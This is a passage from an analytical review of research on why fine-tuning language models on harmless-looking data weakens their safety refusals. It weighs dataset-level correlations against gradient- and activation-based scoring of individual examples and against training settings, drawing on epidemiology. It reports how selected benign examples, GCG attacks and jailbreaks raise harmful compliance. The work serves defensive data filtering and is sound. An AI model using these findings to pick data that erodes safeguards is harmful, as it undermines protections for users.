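The trial did not refute the hypothesis, because women in the programme cut their fat intake less than the planners had hoped. The gap between the groups was 10.7 percentage points of energy after one year and 8.1 after six, while the plan had assumed a gap of 13 falling to 11. A smaller change in diet should produce an effect smaller than 14%, so a true reduction of about 9% would fit the planners' theory fairly well. Later cohorts have not settled the matter. *Nutrition and Breast Cancer* reports a link between fat and tumours that respond to hormones in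 a European cohort of 337,327 women, while *Dietary Fat Intake* lists several large cohorts with no significant association.

The trial is still instructive about inferring causes from group averages. Even its planners' optimistic assumption cannot explain the gap between continents. If risk is proportional to the share of fat in the diet, women with one-seventh the risk of those who get 40% of their energy from fat would have to get less than 6% from fat. Most of the international difference must therefore come from something else, however closely fat intake correlates with it.

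The trial did not isolate the effect of fat either. Women in the programme also ate at least one more daily serving of fruit and vegetables, and in the first year they lost about two kilograms more than the others. If the programme does prevent cancer, any of these changes could be the reason. Fraser and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced the answers in their training data, but a machine-learning researcher can run another experiment within days, using an edit that changes less.

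### When group averages are enough, and when they aren't

Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, explains that group data do not show the joint distribution of the variables within each group. Wakefield (2007), in *Ecologic Studies Revisited*, likewise traces the bias in group comparisons to variation in the exposure and its confounders within groups, which the data cannot show. According to Wakefield, only data on individuals can remove this bias without assumptions that nobody can check.

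There is a case in which averages suffice. Suppose that people exposed to some hazard have a risk p₁ of falling ill and everyone else has a risk p₀, and that both are the same in every group. A group in which a share s of the people are exposed then has the rate

p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) · s.

When the groups are plotted against s, they lie on a straight line whose slope is exactly the effect on an individual. The statistician Leo Goodman worked out conditions of this kind a few years after Robinson's warning. *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* reports that Goodman's conditions did little to stop social scientists from abandoning aggregate data.

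*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) examines three ways the comparison goes wrong, each corresponding to a part of the formula. The baseline risk p₀ may vary with s across groups, as in Robinson's data, where natives were more literate in the places with many immigrants. The effect p₁ − p₀ may also differ between groups, or the researcher may measure s badly.

Random errors in recording an exposure usually make its effect look smaller in comparisons of individuals, but they make it look larger in comparisons of groups, as Brenner, Savitz and colleagues (1992) show in *Effects of Nondifferential Exposure Misclassification in Ecologic Studies*. Suppose exposure raises the risk of an illness from 1% to 2%, and 10% of people are exposed in one town and 50% in another. The towns' illness rates are then 1.1% and 1.5%. A questionnaire that detects 80% of exposed people and wrongly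 records 10% of the others as exposed will put the exposed shares at 17% and 45%. The same difference in illness now appears over a narrower range of exposure, so the line through the two towns implies that exposure adds 1.43 percentage points of risk, when it really adds 1. Comparing individuals in the second town by their recorded exposure would give only 0.71.

Automatic text classifiers also make errors of this kind. If the classifier had the same error rates on every dataset, the order of the datasets would stay the same, so the rank correlations in the six-dataset study would not change. The errors would still distort an estimate of how much each unit of toxicity raises the ASR.

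The formula also treats exposure as something a person either has or lacks. Toxicity varies by degree, and its effect may not be linear. Suppose two datasets each have 1,000 examples and a mean toxicity of 0.03. In the first, every example scores 0.03. In the second, 970 examples score 0 and 30 score 1. If the harm of an example is proportional to the square of its toxicity and the harms add up, the total is 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9 for the first dataset and 30 × 1² = 30 for the second. The second dataset would do about 33 times as much harm, but a table of dataset means would list the same value for both.

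More generally, if an example with toxicity t does harm a + bt + ct², the average harm in a dataset is

a + b·t̄ + c·(t̄² + s²),

where t̄ is the mean toxicity and s² is now its variance within the dataset. A comparison of means leaves s² out. For real datasets this can be the larger part. Pandey and colleagues report that prompts in CB Harmful have a mean toxicity of 0.033 and a standard deviation of 0.104, so s² is ten times t̄². Individual prompts there range from 0.0005 to 0.991, whereas no prompt in the engineering data exceeds 0.019.

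The published means and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of ηₓ², the share of variance that lies between datasets. With equal weight given to Alpaca, the engineering and legal data, and the two harmful datasets, the estimate is about 82% for response length, 53% for the type-token ratio (TTR) of responses, 6% for prompt toxicity and 2% for response toxicity. Dataset means therefore capture most of the variation in response length but very little of the variation in toxicity.

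### The dataset as the treated unit

These warnings concern inferences from groups to individuals, and a defender of dataset comparisons can answer that most of the argument for them doesn't depend on such inferences. A state's illiteracy rate summarizes a property of individual people, whereas an ASR is a property of the model itself. The researcher trains the model on the entire dataset, much as a doctor gives a patient a whole course of treatment, and then measures the result.

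Morgenstern allows for this reply by distinguishing ecological studies meant to learn about the risks of individuals from those meant to learn about the rates of groups. The claim that datasets with longer responses produce more vulnerable models is about groups, so it involves no ecological fallacy. Neither does the stronger claim that lengthening all the responses in a dataset would raise the ASR, though confounding could still make that claim false.

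Some epidemiologists also think their field took Robinson's warning too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* questions the belief that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, gives the example of radioactive iodine and thyroid cancer in Ukraine, where group comparisons suggested a link that case-control and cohort studies later confirmed. A group correlation can be right, but it needs checking because nobody can tell from the correlation alone whether it is.

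A group's makeup can also affect its members' risk. In the nineteenth century, the sociologist Émile Durkheim found that Prussian provinces with more Protestants had more suicides. Lancaster University's *Methods for Spatially Aggregated Data* points out that the suicide rate among people who were not Protestant was highest in the most Protestant provinces, and that this appears to explain the pattern. A person's risk seems to have depended on who else lived nearby, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that Protestants killed themselves more often.

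Training examples probably behave in a similar way, which complicates the very idea of a harmful example. A single example has no ASR, because nobody tests a model on the strength of one example's membership in its training data. To give it an outcome, one has to define the effect of including it:

effect of example i = ASR after training on D − ASR after training on D without i.

This number depends on the rest of D. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples of the same kind, the first ten raised its harmfulness rate by an average of 8.7 percentage points each, and the next ninety by an average of 0.03 each. The fixed harm scores in the invented datasets above were a simplification, because a real example's effect changes with the dataset it is in.

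Researchers commit the fallacy when they use results about datasets to decide which examples to remove, as Pandey and colleagues do when they offer their findings as a guide to filtering. A property can track harm across datasets without identifying the harmful examples in them. Response toxicity had one of the strongest correlations with the ASR across the six datasets, but its mean in CB Harmful, the most damaging dataset, was only 0.020. Since scores cannot fall below zero, at most about 4% of the responses can score above 0.5 with a mean that low. A filter that deleted those responses would leave at least about 4,800 of the 4,994 examples, most of them presumably compliant answers in polite language. Qi and colleagues undid a model's refusals with far fewer examples.

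Even if mean response length causes vulnerability, deleting examples with long responses will reliably lower the ASR only if the mean has the same effect however it is changed: by shortening every answer, deleting the longest, or adding short ones. Under that strong premise, deletion should lower the ASR by lowering the mean, regardless of what each deleted example was doing. In invented dataset C, deletion lowered the mean length but raised the mean harm. Testing whether the premise holds for deletion requires an experiment that deletes examples, not one that shortens answers.

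### Meta-regression

The six-dataset study resembles a meta-regression in medicine more closely than it resembles a comparison of countries. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials of one treatment. When the results differ, researchers may run a meta-regression, which relates the size of the effect in each trial to a characteristic of the trial, such as the patients' mean age. In the six-dataset study, each fine-tuning run corresponds to a trial, the change in ASR corresponds to the treatment effect, and a feature such as mean response length corresponds to the patients' mean age.

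Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) set out the rules for such analyses in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, which is a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence. They generally advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten trials. They also repeat the usual advice to have at least ten trials for each characteristic in the model, and warn that even ten are too few when the characteristic is unevenly spread. By that standard, a model with all thirteen of Pandey and colleagues' features would need 130 datasets. Testing the features one at a time, as Pandey and colleagues do, would still need ten. Harada and colleagues' ten datasets just meet the minimum for one feature. Some of the features are also very unevenly spread. For example, mean prompt toxicity is near 0.03 in the two harmful datasets and below 0.002 in Alpaca, engineering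 and law.

These numbers are rules of thumb, and a very strong relation might be detectable in fewer trials. The handbook's other advice, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is to choose a few characteristics in advance, have a scientific reason for each, and consider a stricter significance threshold when examining more than one or two. Searching through thirteen characteristics, as the six-dataset study did, is reasonable in exploratory work, but it makes the highest-ranked ones less trustworthy.

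A meta-regression can also miss real effects. Deeks and colleagues give the example of trials that each include patients aged 18 to 60 and have similar mean ages. Age might strongly affect how well the treatment works, but comparing trial averages would not reveal this. The relation across trials can even run in the opposite direction from the relation within each trial. Similar averages may also hide an effect of response sentiment in the six-dataset study. In the five datasets considered above, single responses range from strongly negative to strongly positive, but the dataset means all lie between 0.04 and 0.10. The near-zero correlation between sentiment and the ASR is therefore weak evidence that sentiment doesn't matter.

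Comparisons between trials can be confounded even when every trial is perfect. Patients are randomly assigned to treatments within a trial, but not to the trials themselves, so any comparison between trials is observational. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants between siblings, where success might be strongly related to the donor's age. The donor's age is probably irrelevant in itself, but siblings tend to be close in age, and the patient's own age likely affects the outcome.

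Deeks and colleagues consider relations observed within trials more reliable than relations between trials, and more convincing still when they recur across trials. The same holds for fine-tuning datasets. Researchers have to compare the examples inside one dataset, or edited versions of it, and then repeat the comparison on other datasets to see whether the relation recurs.

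## The case for scoring individual training examples

Some researchers look for the cause of weakened refusals inside a single dataset. They argue that whether an example does damage depends on the model as well as the text, because the way a training step changes the weights depends on their current values. An example changes a model little if the model would have given almost the same response anyway, but it may change another model a lot. A dataset's mean response length or toxicity is the same for every model, so on this view such features are at best proxies for the real cause.

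### How to score an example

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, start from the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights. The gradient, g(z) for an example z, lists how the loss would change with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. After one step on z with learning rate η, the loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

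η · ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose z′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer. If the product is large and positive, training on z also makes that compliant answer more likely, even if z is a recipe for soup.

He and colleagues took ten harmful requests and averaged the gradients for compliant answers (g_harm) and for safe answers to the same requests (g_safe). The score of an example is

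⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

To illustrate the subtraction, suppose g_harm is (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe is (0.8, −0.6). The first number represents what harmful and safe answers have in common, and the second represents how they differ. A training example with gradient (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 to both, so it scores 0. An example with gradient (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.6 to g_harm and −0.6 to g_safe, so it scores 1.2. Ranking by similarity to harmful answers alone would put the first example on top, even though it moves the model equally towards complying and refusing.

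A score can also do without harmful reference data. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) reason that harmful examples are outliers to a model trained to be safe, and that harmless-looking outliers might push the weights in the same direction. Their starting point is the squared length of an example's own gradient, ⟨g(z), g(z)⟩, but this gives high scores to very short responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, explain why. A model is usually uncertain about the first token of a response and surprised when a response ends early, and a short response has few other tokens to dilute these losses. Guan and colleagues therefore use

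log(⟨g(z), g(z)⟩ + 1) + log(response length + 1).

Wang and colleagues propose a score of their own, SQSD, which uses directions in the space of weights. They fine-tune one copy of a model on unsafe examples and subtract the original weights to get a danger direction. A second copy, trained to prefer safe answers, gives a safety direction. They then calculate how one training step on an example would change each weight matrix, scale the change to length 1 (which removes the bias towards short responses), and add up

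⟨change, danger direction⟩ − ⟨change, safety direction⟩

over all the matrices.

The idea of scoring individual examples came from watching weights drift during training on harmless data. While Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score, assigned by another model, fell only from about 5 to 4 during the first and fastest part of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed.

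The activation score in *DataShield* compares two responses to the same prompt. If v is the compliance direction, y′ the response in the dataset and y the response the original model would give, the score is

(h(y′) − h(y)) · v,

where h is the average of the activations over a response. An example scores high if its response lies further along the compliance direction than the model's own. This is the relational view in its plainest form, because the same response can score high for one model and low for another.

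### High-scoring, low-scoring and random subsets

To test a score, researchers fine-tune copies of one model on equally large subsets of one dataset. In one such test, He and colleagues removed openly harmful entries by keyword, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on subsets of 100 examples. They gave each model 520 harmful requests and averaged the results over five runs. Because they used no attack, the results show how often the models complied with harmful requests, though researchers in this area usually call this the attack success rate.

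| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model complied with none of the requests, and a model trained on 100 openly harmful examples complied with 65.8%. The random and the selected examples came from the same dataset, so the gap in compliance between the models trained on them was caused by the choice of examples, not by differences between datasets in authors or purpose.

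The ranking worked only when it subtracted similarity to safe answers. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by similarity to harmful answers alone, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did more damage (53.1%) than the 100 highest-ranked (46.6%). With both reference sets, the rates were 3.8% for the lowest-ranked and 66.5% for the highest-ranked.

Later tests of the gradient score on newer models gave mixed results. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, the mean rating was 3.70 with 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradients and 1.76 with 100 random ones. With LoRA, the selected examples did slightly less damage than the random ones (1.18 against 1.31).

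Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, checking whether a score puts a whole dataset in the right order. They ranked Alpaca and Dolly by each score, formed five subsets of 1,000 examples from highest to lowest, and trained a separate model on each. With the gradient score of He and colleagues, the top subset of Dolly did the least damage to Qwen3-8B (3.5% harmful compliance) and the middle subset did the most (38.7%). Damage fell steadily from the top subset to the bottom one in one of the six combinations of model and dataset for this score, and in none for the score of Guan and colleagues. The retest may not be quite fair to He and colleagues, who used only the start of each response, because Wang and colleagues don't mention this restriction in describing their version.

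SQSD did much better. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, one version gave rates of 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% from the top subset to the bottom. The order was right in 10 of 12 settings, which combined three models, two datasets and two danger directions. A score unrelated to damage would put five subsets in the right order about once in 120 times.

However, this count somewhat overstates SQSD's success. SQSD has to start from a particular state of the model, and Wang and colleagues normally chose the state where safety was most sensitive to movement along the direction. When that state failed to predict the damage consistently, they sometimes used a lower-ranked one. They did this in three of the 12 settings, all of which count among the ten successes. Without those three, the score succeeded in seven of nine settings, still far more than expected by chance. But someone screening new data would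 not know which starting state to choose, because the damage would not have happened yet.

Wang and colleagues had no random subset, so their results don't show whether the top fifth is worse than an ordinary sample. *DataShield* includes that comparison, again with subsets of 1,000. On a collection of plainly asked harmful requests, the rates of harmful compliance were:

| Model and dataset | Original model | Random | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
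|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% |

The highest and lowest scores within Dolly differ by at least 73 points for every model. In the six-dataset study, the most and least damaging datasets differed by about 42 points. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a dataset average can hide a lot of variation.

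### Removing the high-scoring examples

Removing high-scoring examples may help little, even if they do the most damage, as Qi and colleagues' results with 10 and 100 harmful examples showed.

*DataShield* tested removal on random samples of 10,000 examples, deleting the 20% with the highest scores. This lowered Llama 3.1's harmful compliance from 61.8% to 32.5% after training on Alpaca and from 80.5% to 47.0% after training on Dolly, compared with 11.0% for the original model. Filtering therefore prevented roughly half of the increase, and the remaining 80% of the data still caused the rest. *DataShield* didn't compare this with deleting a random 20%, so some of the improvement might come from having fewer examples. Several of the Dolly figures for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 are identical, which suggests a copying error, but the Llama 3.1 figures don't have this problem.

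Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, included that comparison and worked on a much larger scale. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. To make this affordable, they used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, calculated gradients only in its last four blocks of layers, and compressed them. The scoring took about an hour on eight processors. They then removed 20% of the data in different ways, trained four other models three times each, and attacked them with GCG. The mean attack success rates were:

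| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Removal by a language model that rates the text | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Removal by the gradient score of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal by the new gradient score | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

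Compared with removing examples at random, removing them by the new score lowered the attack success rate by 15, 10, 7 and 3 points. Against an attack that spreads a harmful request over a conversation, the models were 3 to 7 points safer than after training on all the data. Their general abilities barely declined. The comparison with random removal is the most direct evidence in this line of work that deleting selected examples makes models safer, because it shows that the smaller dataset is not the reason.

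It is weaker evidence that gradients reveal something a reader of the text could not see. The language model rated how unsafe each example was on a whole-number scale from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. Seven unrelated parts of Tulu 3, covering mathematics, code, tables and science, each lost between 15.4% and 15.7% of their examples. This suggests that few of those examples had high ratings and that random draws filled most of the quota. When Reddy and colleagues removed only 10% of the data for Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate was 35.0% with the text ratings and 33.7% with gradients, a difference well within the margin of error. The gradient score did better only at 20%. At 40%, neither method improved on the unfiltered data.

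### Does similarity explain the damage?

If a score works, there should be a reason harmless text undoes safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that refusals break down when the fine-tuning data resemble the original safety training data. They suggest that safety training on a narrow range of text produces refusals that further training on similar text easily overwrites.

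Unusually, they tested this by keeping the fine-tuning data fixed and varying the safety data. They gave Llama-2-7B general instruction training together with safety examples, choosing those whose activations were most similar to the later fine-tuning data, those least similar, or a random set. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmfulness score was about 7% before fine-tuning in all three cases. After fine-tuning it was:

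| Fine-tuning data | Most similar safety data | Random safety data | Least similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 list-style examples from Alpaca | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |

The differences mostly match what Hsiung and colleagues expected, but they are small. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the score by about 38 points with the safety data most similar to it and by 33 points with the least similar, so most of the damage occurred regardless of similarity. With 1,000 safety examples, the random set did worst on Alpaca, at 56.3%. The 10.33-point reduction in the paper's abstract matches a condition in which the researchers also mixed safety examples into Alpaca during fine-tuning. The safety examples most similar to Alpaca may also differ from the least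 similar ones in subject or length, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

Springer and colleagues deny that similarity is the explanation. They argue that overlap between datasets cannot fully explain why seemingly similar tasks affect safety so differently, and they cite an earlier paper by Hsiung and colleagues for the point that natural measures predict the effect of a task poorly. Their own explanation is geometric. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δθ, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

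½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's behaviour on safety-related prompts responds to a change of the weights in each direction. F is large in only a few directions. Training on an unrelated task may at first avoid them, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path into a sensitive direction. The distance moved in that direction then grows with the square of the training time t. Since the loss grows with the square of the distance, it grows with t⁴, so early in training twice as many steps would do 16 times the damage.

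This resembles the slow start and sudden drop that Wang and colleagues observed in Qwen3-8B. But the proof assumes that the fine-tuning task bends the path this way, and Springer and colleagues could not check the assumption on real data because the calculation takes too much compute. They instead tested a simpler overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights in sensitive directions. When they retrained all the weights, the score separated harmful data and bad medical or financial advice from ordinary data. But it did not clearly separate the 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradients, which are the kind of harmless-looking data the theory should explain. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness.

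Springer and colleagues also conclude that better data filtering cannot solve the problem, because the fragility is built into gradient-based training. Their own results don't quite support their claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, since two LoRA runs on Llama-3.2-3B ended at 1.10, against 1.11 for the original model. Five of the six low-scoring subsets in *DataShield* left the model safer than before, which is stronger evidence against that claim.

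Part of this disagreement arises because "similarity" can mean different things. Hsiung and colleagues compare the activations that texts produce, Springer and colleagues object mainly to explanations based on overlapping data, and He and colleagues compare gradients. A soup recipe and a burglary plan have little content in common, but training on either may change the model's weights in similar ways. Gradient scores can therefore help identify examples that weaken safety even if similarity of content explains little of the effect.

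Research on scores that use a single gradient still conflicts. According to the geometric theory, these scores miss any damage that arises later in training, as the path bends. Wang and colleagues found that the state of the model matters. When they calculated SQSD at an insensitive state, harmful compliance after training on the top subset was 38.4% instead of 71.3%. But Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients in a model they had not fine-tuned, and their filter still worked, so a single gradient apparently captures part of the danger.

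### How much depends on the model

Scores from one model often carry over to another, though they should be of little use there if damage depended strongly on the particular model. Wang and colleagues scored Alpaca with Llama 3.1 8B and trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting subsets. Harmful compliance fell steadily from 42.6% with the top subset to 1.6% with the bottom one. Reddy and colleagues' scores from a small Qwen model also worked for Llama and Olmo models. Either the text itself accounts for part of the damage, or these models are similar in the ways that affect it.

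In another experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the result depended heavily on which model they used. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers. In a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code, a random insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In the original Mistral model, it was closer only 43.1% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. So a score calculated before fine-tuning would have missed the connection between insecure code and harmful answers.

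Text-only methods also do better than the relational view implies. Wang and colleagues included a reward model that rates the safety of each example without access to the model to be trained. The gap in harmful compliance between its top and bottom subsets averaged 43.8 points, against 49.9 for SQSD, but it ordered all five subsets correctly in only one of six cases. Some of the "harmless" examples are visibly dubious. One high-scoring Dolly example in *DataShield* explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. A feature that counted such answers might be quite informative about a company's dataset, even if mean toxicity isn't.

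### Lists, mathematics and length

He and colleagues found that their selected examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. This doesn't show that these formats weaken refusals, because the experiment varied the score rather than the format. The prevalence of lists is only a correlation across examples, as open to confounding as a correlation across datasets. They also report that random mathematics examples did more damage than random examples from general instruction datasets, but this is a comparison between datasets, which the method was meant to avoid.

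Later results on mathematics conflict. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4% of three mathematics collections in Tulu 3, all below the overall rate of 20%. When Springer and colleagues retrained all the weights of two models on 100 random examples, school mathematics made Qwen3-1.7B more harmful than Alpaca data did (3.42 against 2.92) but made Llama-3.2-3B less harmful (1.38 against 1.76). The relational view would predict this reversal between models, so a warning against mathematics data would be wrong for some of them.

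Response length, one of the two strongest correlates in the six-dataset study, is no more consistent. In *DataShield*, high-scoring Dolly examples have longer responses than low-scoring ones, but the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed were clearly shorter than the rest in six of 11 parts of Tulu 3. When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly by response length and trained Qwen3-8B on the five subsets, they found no consistent relation between length and damage, although the subset with the shortest responses, averaging three tokens, did the least damage (1.8%). That result might be due to task type rather than length, because the low-scoring examples in *DataShield* are mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage, which tend to have short answers.

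Reddy and colleagues found more failed runs of Python code and more arithmetic told as a story in the data they removed. They call such patterns "suggestive rather than established" and point out that others can test them by deleting only those examples and retraining.

Selecting examples by score may also weaken safety just by making the training data more uniform. *DataShield* reports tests of several rival scores on Llama 3 fine-tuned with subsets of Dolly. Random subsets led to 37.0% harmful compliance. With the gradient score of He and colleagues, the rate was 79.3% for the highest-scoring examples and 55.5% for the lowest. With Llama Guard, a classifier that reads only the text, the rates were 82.5% and 66.8%. Even the lowest-scoring examples were therefore less safe than random ones, when they should have been safer if the scores measured only danger.

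Hsiung and colleagues offer a possible reason. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by activations and drew 100 examples from a cluster of list-style questions, without using any harmful reference data. These examples did 15.7% more damage than the 100 ranked highest by He and colleagues' method. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the examples are to each other. Similarity can't fully explain the damage, because the lowest-scoring examples in *DataShield* come mainly from a few kinds of task and do almost no damage. Still, comparing selected examples with a random subset controls only for the dataset and the number of examples. A stricter comparison would also match the selected examples in variety, length and type of task.

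## The case that training settings and measurement explain much of the difference

The same dataset can produce different attack success rates (ASRs) if the training recipe, random seed or judge changes. Some researchers suspect that these factors explain much of the difference that others attribute to the data. If they are right, a study with one fine-tuned model per dataset, such as the six-dataset study, ranks datasets partly by chance and arbitrary choices in training and testing.

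### The same data with different recipes

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) blame poor training settings for much of the damage to safety that harmless data seem to do. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches before each update to the weights. They counted an answer to a harmful request as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

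| Training data | Unsafe answers, ordinary settings | Unsafe answers, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% |
| Ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples | 45.8% | 0.0% |

The data in each row are the same, so the settings caused the difference. The models with better settings had still learned from the data. On a test of instruction following scored from 1 to 10, the Dolly model improved from 4.46 to 4.89, while the Alpaca model fell from 4.98 to 4.67. Switching to LoRA also cut the rate for Dolly to 3.7%.

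Kim and colleagues think that safe behaviour persists only in a narrow region around the original weights, and that large or erratic training steps move the model out of it. They tested this by adding random noise to the weights. With enough noise, the model stopped refusing, while its usefulness declined only slowly. Random noise has no topic, length or vocabulary, so a model can lose its refusals without learning anything harmful from its training text.

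Some of the improvement from better settings may be luck, because the best settings came from trying many combinations. Against jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, better settings lowered the Dolly model's rate of unsafe answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The choice of data also mattered under ordinary settings. ORCA, another instruction dataset, led to unsafe answers 0.0% of the time with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000, about the sizes of Dolly and Alpaca.

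In newer models, too, training settings can greatly affect harmful compliance. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming tasks, with three seeds each. Harmful compliance averaged 43.7% with LoRA and 75.6% when they trained all the weights. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 27.4% and 52.0%.

Forty LoRA runs were also tested at intermediate points. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50 and 22 after 200. In the other 18 runs, the median rise was zero throughout. Longer training increased the damage from some datasets without making the rest dangerous. The data and the training recipe interact, so a dataset does not have the same effect on safety under every recipe.

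*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the ordinary drift of the weights during harmless fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals. Its main evidence comes from models trained on just 100 harmless examples. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety lowered one model's ASR from 83.0% to 54.2%, but the ASR stayed above 52% in every version tested. The claim can't be true of all fine-tuning, though, because most of the low-scoring subsets in *DataShield* left models safer than before, and Fraser and colleagues found much less damage when a model trained on its own answers.

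People who use a commercial fine-tuning service may not know the full training procedure. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, training on Alpaca and Dolly made it less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards. If so, comparisons of datasets through that interface would measure the combined effect of the data and the safeguards.

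### Luck in training

Fraser and colleagues tested how much safety results vary when nothing important changes. They trained a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Dolly and, separately, on the same number of examples from Alpaca, for five passes with five seeds, and saved each model after every pass. Including the runs on self-generated answers, this gave 150 saved models. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, so the finding that fine-tuning on such data weakens safety does not depend on the seed, although the size of the effect does. The widest range between seeds was 73% to 82%, for Llama on Dolly after four passes.

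The 138 models of Cao and colleagues can be used to compare the effects of seeds and datasets. The main grid has seven chat models, five datasets and three seeds, or 105 runs, all with the same LoRA recipe. Another 15 runs use a model with a different architecture, and 18 train all the weights. Across the 40 pairs of model and dataset in the LoRA runs, the gap in harmful compliance between the highest and lowest of the three seeds had a median of 5 percentage points and a maximum of 26. The widest gap was for Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca, where harmful compliance was 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% depending on the seed.

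The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, were:

| Training data | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 59.0% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| Dolly | 57.6% | 34.0% | 44.1% |
| Code-Alpaca | 38.2% | 42.7% | 35.8% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A researcher who used only seed 0 would rank Alpaca as the most damaging dataset and Code-Alpaca as the third, but one who used only seed 1 would rank Code-Alpaca first. With every seed, all three of the top datasets are much more damaging than MedQA or GSM8K.

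Across all 15 runs, differences between the dataset averages account for 92% of the variance in harmful compliance, and differences between seeds account for the rest. Among the nine runs on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, the dataset averages account for 15%. Randomly assigning those nine results to three datasets would give 25% on average, so these runs show no sign that the three datasets differ in their effect on harmful compliance.

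More runs would help, but slowly. If results for one dataset vary between seeds with a standard deviation s, the difference between two datasets with n runs each has a standard error of

s · √(2/n).

For Llama on Alpaca, the standard deviation of the results is about 12 points. With one run per dataset, the standard error of the difference between two datasets is 17 points, and reducing it to 5 takes 12 runs per dataset. Results for other models vary less. For example, the three results for Qwen3-8B on Alpaca range from 24.7% to 26.4%.

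The larger pattern in the grid is the difference between kinds of data. Across the seven main models, Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. Mathematics and medical questions did so in only 3 of 42 runs, all of them GSM8K runs on OLMo-2-13B. On that model, GSM8K added 23 to 35 points, far more than Code-Alpaca did. The increase appeared with all three seeds, so it probably reflects a real interaction between the model and the dataset.

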